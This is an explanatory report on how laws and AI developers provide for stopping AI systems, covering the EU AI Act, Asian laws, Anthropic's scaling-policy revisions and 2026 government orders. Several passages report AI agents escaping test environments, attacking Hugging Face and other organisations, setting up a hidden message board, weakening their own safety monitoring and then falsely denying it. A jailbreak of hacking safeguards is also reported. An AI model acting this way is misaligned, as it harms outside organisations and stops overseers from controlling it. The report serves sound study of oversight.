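Article 20 applies when a provider has reason to consider that its system breaches the Act. According to the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must "immediately take the necessary corrective actions" to make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also inform its distributors and the deployers. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of turnover.

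The duty to recall a system arises from a breach of the rules, so harm alone does not trigger it. The vendor might argue that it tested the system properly and that the bank's applicants differ from the people in its data. If it is right, it must investigate the risk with the bank and inform the authority, but Article 20 does not require it to recall the system.

Even a vendor that accepts it is at fault may choose to correct the system while the banks keep using it, much as Tesla did with Autosteer. This could be reasonable if the correction takes a day, but hardly if it takes six months. The vendor can disable the system for all the banks at once if it runs on the vendor's servers, but needs the banks' cooperation if they run their own copies.

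If the bank puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it, the bank replaces the vendor as the provider. Perez points out that the duty to act can therefore pass to the party less able to stop the system. The 2026 amendments help somewhat, because the original provider must now tell the new one about known failures and give it access for testing, or risk a fine. But this cooperation is meant to show that the system complies, and the original provider has no explicit duty to help stop the system.

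### The national authority's powers

If neither company acts, the national market surveillance authority can intervene. This is the regulator that checks products already on sale, and for a bank's credit-scoring system it is normally the financial supervisor. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 79* gives the main procedure:

1. The authority must evaluate a system if it has "sufficient reason" to consider that it presents a risk.
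2. If the system breaches the Act, the authority must order the operator (here the vendor or the bank) to correct, withdraw or recall it. The operator gets at most 15 working days, or less if other EU product law sets a shorter limit.
3. If the operator does not act adequately, the authority must itself restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system in its own country.
4. Other countries' authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must take suitable measures too.

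The authority can order a recall, which covers the banks as well as new buyers. But the evaluation has no deadline, and the operator normally gets at least ten working days to comment before the authority gives an order. If the operator then has another 15 working days to comply, the bank could go on using the system for five weeks after the evaluation and wrongly reject nearly 60 more people. In urgent cases the authority can give the order without first hearing from the operator. General EU product law also requires the authority to have a seriously dangerous product withdrawn or recalled if nothing else will remove the danger.

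Three other articles fill gaps in this procedure. Article 80 covers providers that wrongly classify a system as not high-risk, and lets the authority fine those that did so to evade the rules. OMB's rule for US agencies has no such penalty. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that follow every rule but are still dangerous. The authority must then require measures to ensure that the system "no longer presents that risk", so the vendor could no longer defend itself by showing that it complied. Article 83 covers missing paperwork or safety marks, and lets the authority restrict or recall a system if the operator does not correct the problem.

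The Act's list of fines does not include disobeying a national authority's order, so the penalty for that depends on national law. The underlying breach is still subject to the Act's EU-wide maximum fine.

Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office supervises a vendor that built both the scoring system and the general-purpose model underneath it, while the national authority still supervises the bank. The authority can ask the AI Office to act, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will. In that time the system could wrongly reject 200 more people, unless the bank suspends it or the national authority makes the bank do so.

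Once the AI Office acts, it can fine the vendor and add a penalty of up to 5% of the vendor's average daily turnover for each day the vendor disobeys. For a vendor with an annual turnover of €1 billion, that is up to about €137,000 a day. A daily penalty suits a duty to stop because the total grows for as long as the system keeps running.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Suppose the vendor built its system on another company's general-purpose model, and the bias comes from that model. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that the model's provider restrict, withdraw or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses the request faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article sets no deadline for complying.

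The Commission may first hold talks with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers. Biased lending at one bank would probably not justify withdrawing a model that thousands of other organisations use, especially if the vendor could correct the bias in its own system. Article 93 is better suited to a model that is dangerous in most of its uses.

A voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Providers that sign it promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. But Perez notes that each provider decides for itself whether its model's risks are unacceptable.

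### What applies in December 2026

| | Who must act | Trigger | Time limit | Maximum fine | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 14: stop control | Provider | None; covers every high-risk system | Before sale | €15 million or 3% | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 26(5): suspend use | Deployer | Reason to consider that use may present a risk | No fixed period | €15 million or 3% | As above |
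| Article 20: correct, withdraw, disable or recall | Provider | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act | Immediately | €15 million or 3% | As above |
| Articles 79–83: orders about AI systems | National authority, then the operator | Usually a risk and a breach; sometimes either alone | At most 15 working days under Article 79 | Depends on national law | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93: requests about general-purpose models | Commission, then the model's provider | "Where necessary and appropriate" | None stated | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2026 |

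If the bank found the fault today, the AI Act would not oblige it to suspend the system. According to the National Law Review, credit assessment is among the uses whose requirements take effect in December 2027. The authority's powers already apply, but Article 79 requires a breach, and the vendor cannot breach requirements that have not taken effect. Applicants still have other legal protections, since EU law already forbids racial discrimination in services and a data protection authority can ban the unlawful use of personal data.

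The exemption for existing systems is more serious than the delay. A system first sold in the EU before 2 December 2027 will fall under the Act's high-risk rules only if the vendor later changes its design significantly. According to the amending regulation, the vendor can keep selling the same design to new banks. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore use an old scoring system indefinitely with no duty under the Act to suspend it. If removing the bias required a significant redesign, the vendor would lose its exemption, which gives it a reason not to fix the bias.

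The European Union said it delayed the rules because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up their authorities. Without standards, vendors would have struggled to show that they met detailed requirements on data and accuracy. But a bank does not need a technical standard to suspend a system it has reason to think is discriminating. The EU could have postponed the design rules and let the duty to suspend take effect in August 2026, although some banks would have had no authority to report to.

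Authorities can already use the Act against prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026, these have included AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can cover a general image generator if such material is a foreseeable, repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

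It is unclear whether any authority has used the powers in Articles 79 to 83 or Article 93. The Commission has been able to order a model's withdrawal or recall since 2 August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). Perez's October 2026 analysis of the Act's stop provisions cites no such order, but two months is too short a time to conclude that authorities will not use their powers. The duties on providers and deployers of high-risk systems have not yet been tested.

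### Who judges the risk

The main weakness of the duty to suspend is that the bank decides when it applies, which Perez calls a "self-judging trigger". The bank loses money by suspending the system, while rejected applicants are the ones harmed if it stays in use. The bank is supposed to monitor the system by following the vendor's instructions, so the vendor influences what the bank looks for. The Act is even more lenient with banks, because following the financial sector's own governance rules counts as adequate monitoring.

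Perez contrasts this with aviation, where an airline doesn't build its aircraft but has its own engineers and flight data, and independent investigators provide a further check on both airline and manufacturer. A bank usually cannot inspect a vendor's model, and regulators are only beginning to learn how to evaluate one.

Applicants have few ways to alert anyone. They can ask the bank to explain the system's part in the decision and complain to the authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. An applicant also sees only their own rejection, not the thousands of decisions that would provide evidence of bias.

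There are still good reasons to leave the first decision with the bank. The bank can act the same day, whereas an authority has to gather evidence and hear the operator. The bank also sees the system's decisions before any regulator does and knows how many loan officers are available to replace the system. It is better placed to notice if suspension would delay 5,000 loans a month or return decisions to loan officers who are even more biased. Without this knowledge, an authority might stop a system that should keep running.

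The trigger is also partly objective, because the bank must suspend if it has *reason to consider* that there is a risk, whatever it concludes. If an analyst's report showed the bias in March and the bank carried on until July, an authority could fine it for those months without proving that its managers believed the report. The threat of a fine should influence the bank while it is deciding whether to suspend.

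But the threat is weak if the bank never commissions the report. The Act could leave the decision to the bank and still require better evidence. For example, it could require the vendor to state in its instructions how large a difference between groups requires suspension, and the bank to measure that difference every quarter. An outside auditor could check the figures. A small lender with few minority applicants would need to combine several quarters or share data with other lenders, because its own quarterly numbers would mostly reflect chance.

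### A public stop button and the rules for return

No public authority may use the stop control that Article 14 requires. An authority can order the vendor or the bank to stop the system, but it has to rely on them to do it. The Act requires the companies and the authority to notify one another, but Perez points out that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

Giving the authority direct access to the control would make the final step faster. It would also give hackers a way to halt lending across a country and make it easier for officials to stop systems they misunderstand. For credit scoring, an order that sets a short deadline and requires proof of compliance would be enough. Direct access is easier to justify for a system that could kill people within minutes, provided the authority has staff who know how to shut it down safely.

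The Act also lacks a procedure for bringing a stopped system back. The bank can resume using the system without anyone else's agreement once it decides that it no longer has reason to see a risk. After an authority's order, the vendor must correct the breach or remove the risk, but the Act does not specify what evidence is enough, who checks it or how soon the authority must answer. A vendor that substantially modifies the system must reassess the system's compliance before selling it, but for credit scoring the vendor carries out that assessment itself. Aviation regulators, by contrast, published the requirements each Boeing 737 MAX had to meet before it could fly.

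The AI Office could partly fill this gap for the systems it supervises by making commitments that a company offers binding. These could set out the tests a system must pass before it returns. The office must publish its decision to make the commitments binding, and it can reopen the case if the company breaks them. Italy's data protection authority did something similar in 2023. After it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority published conditions, and the service returned after about four weeks.

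### Vietnam, South Korea and China

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, gives the state a more direct role. After a serious incident, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall "when necessary", without waiting to see whether the company acts. Existing systems have a year to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance, but the state can ask for a system to be stopped during that time if it determines that the system risks serious harm. A Vietnamese bank's old credit-scoring system would therefore have only a temporary exemption, unlike its European counterpart. Perez considers this the most complete national allocation of responsibility for stopping AI. But the phrase "when necessary" gives officials wide discretion, which makes false stops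 more likely, and the law does not specify who may approve a system's return.

South Korea has two relevant laws. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The trigger does not depend on the company's judgement, but it would not cover unfair loan decisions. The minister can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because so many agencies share it and none is in charge. The newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation. It also funds research into how to implement the older law's emergency shutdown.

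China's powers to suspend AI services serve mainly to control information. Under its 2023 rules for generative AI, regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Rules for human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, also require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop its service and keep the records. Neither set of rules is aimed at bank credit-scoring systems.

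### Seven of forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including laws, international principles, technical standards and companies' own policies. He left out laws about older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that merely prohibit a kind of output, such as deepfakes. He counted a binding stop requirement if an instrument did one of three things:

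- gave a public authority power to order a halt;
- obliged a private party to carry one out;
- required the capacity to halt to be part of the system.

The halt could apply to the system itself or to the service it provides. Measures against a single user did not count.

Seven instruments met this test: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's law, two South Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law, a marginal case, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. Only the EU's Act, Vietnam's law and the older South Korean law provide for stopping a system in operation.

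The proportion depends heavily on what Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty instruments are similar US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which contains a stop requirement. Counting them as one would raise the proportion from 17.5% (seven of 40) to 25% (seven of 28). Several others, such as company policies and international principles, could never have been legally binding. Perez acknowledges that his list is probably incomplete, and it omits OMB's memo requiring US agencies to discontinue noncompliant AI, which seems to meet his test. Binding duties to stop AI are still uncommon on any of these counts. The seven include the EU's duties on providers and deployers of high-risk systems, which have yet to take effect.

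## Frontier developers' own rules for stopping, and how they have worked

Until duties like the EU's take effect, the companies that train the most capable AI models mostly decide for themselves when to stop one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the most detailed promise. In 2023 it committed to pausing if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work that summer, in the weeks after they disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

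### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", an idea it borrowed from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they called for. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more powerful models than it could safely handle. The procedure had four steps:

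1. Test a model every time its effective compute (training effort, adjusted for better methods) grows fourfold, and at least every three months. Set the tests to give warning well before the model becomes dangerous.
2. If a test gives a warning and the next level's safeguards are not ready, pause training and check whether the test was too cautious.
3. If the model really is close to the next level, keep training paused until the company has defined that level and put its security measures in place.
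4. If the model has already passed that level, lock down its weights and decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The rule for models already in use was weaker. If Anthropic found that it had underestimated such a model, it would stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected to have to withdraw a model only rarely. Anthropic made a firmer promise in version 2.2, from May 2025. If it could not adequately protect a running model, even with temporary measures, it would "de-deploy the model" and substitute a less capable one, which amounts to a compulsory rollback.

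A footnote to version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The 2023 policy had allowed lower requirements only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

### What the 2026 revision changed

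Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Firstpost reported that Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead.

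Version 3.4 has applied since 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Commitment | Must Anthropic delay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
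| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' safeguards | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for at most about five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to speed up further.

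The most likely situation is a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, and neither required delay would apply in that case. When neither applies, Anthropic writes only that it "would strongly consider pausing". Version 3.4 also has no equivalent of the 2025 rule about replacing a running model.

The firmest commitments that remain concern disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain in it whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to continue. If they justify continuing mainly by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the decision.

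### Karnofsky's argument and the critics' reply

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks it was never a good idea to promise to pause even if competitors did not, partly because of how the promise affected the people who assessed the models. If they had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required Anthropic to halt or slow development, perhaps for years, because nobody knew how to protect a model's weights from a determined state. This would have badly damaged their company, and Karnofsky thought the public would gain little because competitors would carry on. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the safeguards were nearly ready, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

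He also expected the evidence to stay unclear for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that a new model would be low-risk without them. Nine months later, despite a large controlled trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. He feared that a company pausing on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm.

This account comes from an employee defending his own work, but it is credible because it admits something unflattering about his company. The incentive he describes would also affect any other developer that judges its own models. But it doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the promise, because the company could have kept the threshold and let outsiders judge whether a model had crossed it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report Anthropic's answer that no well-established organisations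 do this work yet. They reply that the company could help create them by committing to use them.

Critics have focused on the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One senior employee, Evan Hubinger, had dismissed a sceptic by writing that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for breaking its word.

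The critics are right that the promise was never a duty, because a duty still applies when the person who has it would rather not comply. Anthropic's board could change the policy whenever it liked, and did so before the most demanding parts applied. But the promise did have some effect. Anthropic says it developed better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons to meet its own standard, and other companies wrote similar policies.

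Williams and Freund were unhappy about the change at first, but came to prefer it to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. Mowshowitz agrees that an early admission was better than quietly breaking the promise later. He also promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

### Whether the rules cover a model already running

Most developers' frameworks concentrate on the decision to train or release a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" dangerous capabilities, and during development if they are "Critical". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a governing body to approve the safety case for a dangerous model before general release, and the company then keeps that case under review.

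In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds each company would set for itself. "Deploy" could include keeping a model in service, and the signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a system's life. But they did not agree on any procedure for withdrawing a system already in use.

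| Rules | What they require for a model already in use |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Stop supplying new customers; add safeguards if there is an emergency |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Replace the model if no adequate safeguard is available |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Nothing fixed, though the company would consider a pause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed condition for withdrawal |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Review the safety case and update the safeguards if necessary |
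| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Do not deploy above the company's own risk threshold; no procedure for withdrawal |

Anthropic's 2025 version was the only one of these policies in which the developer said plainly that it would take a running model out of service, and it lasted nine months. Developers have some reason to concentrate on release, because a model is much easier to hold back when nobody depends on it, as OpenAI found when it tried to retire GPT-4o. But tests before release miss some problems, and a company whose rules end at release has to improvise when those problems appear.

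### The pauses of summer 2026

The first pauses Anthropic disclosed followed incidents rather than a model reaching a capability threshold. After OpenAI announced in July that its agents had attacked another company, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and entered real organisations' systems without permission.

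Anthropic then stopped outside firms' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards success. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, staff built a classifier, a program that checks for dangerous behaviour, and restarted most of the training with it in place. Some high-risk training environments stayed off until someone could review them by hand, and others until an improved classifier was ready.

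Few AI rules contain conditions for restarting like these, and Anthropic applied them to each environment separately instead of restarting everything at once. But Anthropic both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them. Version 3.4 did not require any of these pauses, so they are also evidence that a company may pause without having promised to.

They were narrow, however. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its best released model, and said it had no plan to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly, even though it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much the company had voluntarily revealed, assuming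 that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which outsiders cannot check.

OpenAI's pause in August was more like the advance trigger that Anthropic's original policy described. The newsletter Pondero AI reported in *OpenAI paused Astra training. Anthropic raised its misalignment alarm* (2026) that OpenAI halted frontier training for two weeks because its Astra model was nearing the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, so other work may have continued. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are the first two leading developers to reveal pauses of this kind.

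Customers were using GPT-6 Astra by the autumn, after the two-week pause. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for the model. OpenAI's framework lets the company continue with such a model if its safeguards are good enough, so the release did not necessarily break the rules. Two weeks may have been enough to build those safeguards. But a fixed period is a poor substitute for conditions that must be met before work resumes, because it ends whether or not anyone has solved the problem.

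### How quickly OpenAI stopped its agents

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Three incidents show where a company can lose time.

**The Hugging Face intrusion.** In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Perez notes that OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

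OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly, which found that engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. At one point OpenAI wiped a message board that the agents had set up to communicate, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

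In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI's monitoring reportedly flagged a misbehaving training run within 15 minutes, but the run did not end until about two and a half hours later.

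In the training run, the alarm worked, but the response was slow. In the Hugging Face case, the first signs were present for weeks, but nobody at OpenAI connected them, and Hugging Face had to defend itself. Late notification matters even after an agent has stopped. In the Medicare case, Australian officials had no reason until September to check what the agent had seen or to look for the same weakness elsewhere.

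Reporting laws would help only partly, because the reports go to state officials, not to the organisation whose systems an agent entered. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require them to do so within 72 hours.

OpenAI ran both the tests and the training, so it didn't have the usual difficulty of working out which company controls which part of an agent. These systems should have been easy to stop. But the incidents come from OpenAI's own disclosures, and a company that looked less carefully would have had fewer to report.

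### The 30-minute check

Two Democratic members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, asked OpenAI about the July incident. The company replied on 2 September that its engineers were building automatic shutdown. According to Constantin, automated alerts at the time paged researchers and security engineers, who had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

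This default is well designed because it calls for a pause when there is doubt. It resembles the rule for US agencies, under which a system stops unless someone can supply the missing safeguards. If this default had applied to the training run, with the clock starting at the alert, the run would have stopped about two hours sooner.

AI agents can still do a lot in 30 minutes. Suppose an alert arrives 15 minutes after agents start to misbehave, the responders use their full 30 minutes, and the pause takes another five minutes to take effect. A group of 700 agents would have done more than 580 hours of work by then.

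Automatic shutdown would remove most of that delay, but false alarms would also trigger it. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If an unnecessary pause wastes $20,000 of computing time and a missed intrusion does $10 million of damage, pausing is worthwhile even if only one alert in 500 is real. OpenAI could therefore stop an internal test first and investigate afterwards. Abruptly stopping an agent that runs a customer's payroll or a hospital's schedule is harder to justify, because it could harm people who depend on the agent. Constantin reports that OpenAI is working towards graded responses, with fully automatic shutdown only for severe problems.

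A shutdown triggered by an alert also depends on the monitoring staying on. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of the agents then falsely denied it. The monitoring therefore has to be somewhere the agents have no permission to change.

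OpenAI did not give Casar and Matsui the logs of the July incident. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had briefly and independently investigated the agents' behaviour, so outsiders have seen some of the evidence. But Congress cannot use the letter to check how quickly anyone responded. California's regulator had a similar problem when Cruise's account of a crash omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

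### Six places to halt an agent

When an agent runs outside its developer's tests, different companies usually control the six halting points on Perez's list. Halts further from the agent tend to be more thorough and to interrupt more unrelated activity.

| Where | Who usually controls it | What a halt there does | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Developer | Stops it producing instructions | Actions already under way continue; another model may take over |
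| Connections to other software | Deployer, or the owner of the other software | Takes away the agent's access to email, files or payments | The agent keeps running and may have other access |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud company | Ends the program that turns the model's output into actions | Copies may be running on other servers |
| The servers running the model | Developer or cloud company | Cuts off everyone who relies on those servers | The agent may switch to a model hosted elsewhere |
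| The processors | Data-centre operator | Stops all computing on them | Unrelated customers lose their work |
| The power supply | Data-centre operator or electricity company | Shuts down the building | Other buildings keep running; essential services may fail |

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent starts placing fraudulent orders. If the developer blocks the model, orders the agent has already sent will still arrive. If the company cancels the agent's payment access, the agent can keep emailing suppliers. Stopping it properly means cancelling the access, ending the program, checking for copies and then contacting the suppliers. At least two companies have to cooperate, and both might lack a full record of what the agent has done.

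The same difficulty arose in the July intrusion, even though one company ran all the agents. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but could not switch off the agents, because it did not know who owned them. OpenAI could, but it first had to learn that its agents were responsible. When it removed only the message board, the agents remained and could build another.

Perez would therefore require the companies involved to maintain a working way to stop at each of the six places. He would also give public authorities emergency power over the infrastructure and require safeguards for when a stop fails. The case for this is strongest for the first three places, where a halt affects few other people. Power to cut off processors or electricity is more dangerous because a mistaken order could interrupt thousands of unrelated services. It makes sense only as a last resort.

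### Proposals to pace development

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Amodei followed this on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers agree on checkpoints as their models become more capable, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and OpenAI made the same commitment on evaluators. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei thinks that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that stronger global agreements are unlikely.

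Money is another obstacle to pausing. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that the company signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company owes any unavoidable payments whether or not it pauses, but if it can't make them without new products, it will find a long pause very hard.

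On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next, then over N words

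perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. This measure is attractive because it is a single number that outsiders could check, whereas Anthropic's old thresholds required judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. That is a serious objection, because the agents that attacked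 Hugging Face were dangerous due to the tasks they could carry out.

These proposals concern how fast developers build the next model, but a duty to stop concerns a model people are already using. OpenAI could have kept to an agreed limit on perplexity throughout July even while its agents were inside another company's systems. Embedded evaluators would come closer to solving this, since they might have noticed odd traffic in May and understood it before July. But as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, evaluators can only look and warn, and have no authority to stop anything.

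If a model could do irreversible harm soon after release, an order to withdraw it might come too late, and the only effective precaution would be to delay building it. Slower development would also give companies and regulators time to test their means of stopping models. But Perez argues that failures are normal in systems this complex, whatever pace developers choose, so somebody will still need the authority and means to stop a running model.

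## Government orders to stop frontier models: the June 2026 directive and the bills

On 12 June 2026 the US government made a frontier developer take running models out of service for the first time. It ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone that evening. Both were back in service by 1 July. Congress has never given an agency a specific power to stop a dangerous AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad. Several proposals would create such a power.

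### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June, share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, which used it to find weaknesses in their own systems. It offered Fable 5 to the general public, with classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Security researchers call a way around such safeguards a jailbreak.

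Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found what they considered a jailbreak of Fable 5 and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the model down.

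Accounts differ on how long Anthropic had. Herrera and Nolan describe a 90-minute deadline before the formal order. The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order itself. According to TechYes' *Trump anthropic feud mythos fable white house* (2026), a White House official told Politico that the government had begged Anthropic "for hours". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by 10 pm.

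The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The requirement would stay in force until the department sent another letter, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality and faced criminal and civil penalties for mistakes, so it cut off all users.

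### The legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that these letters also do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

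Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds that the letter cited:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including China and Russia.

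The second ground is a poor fit for an order that also covered Canadians. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

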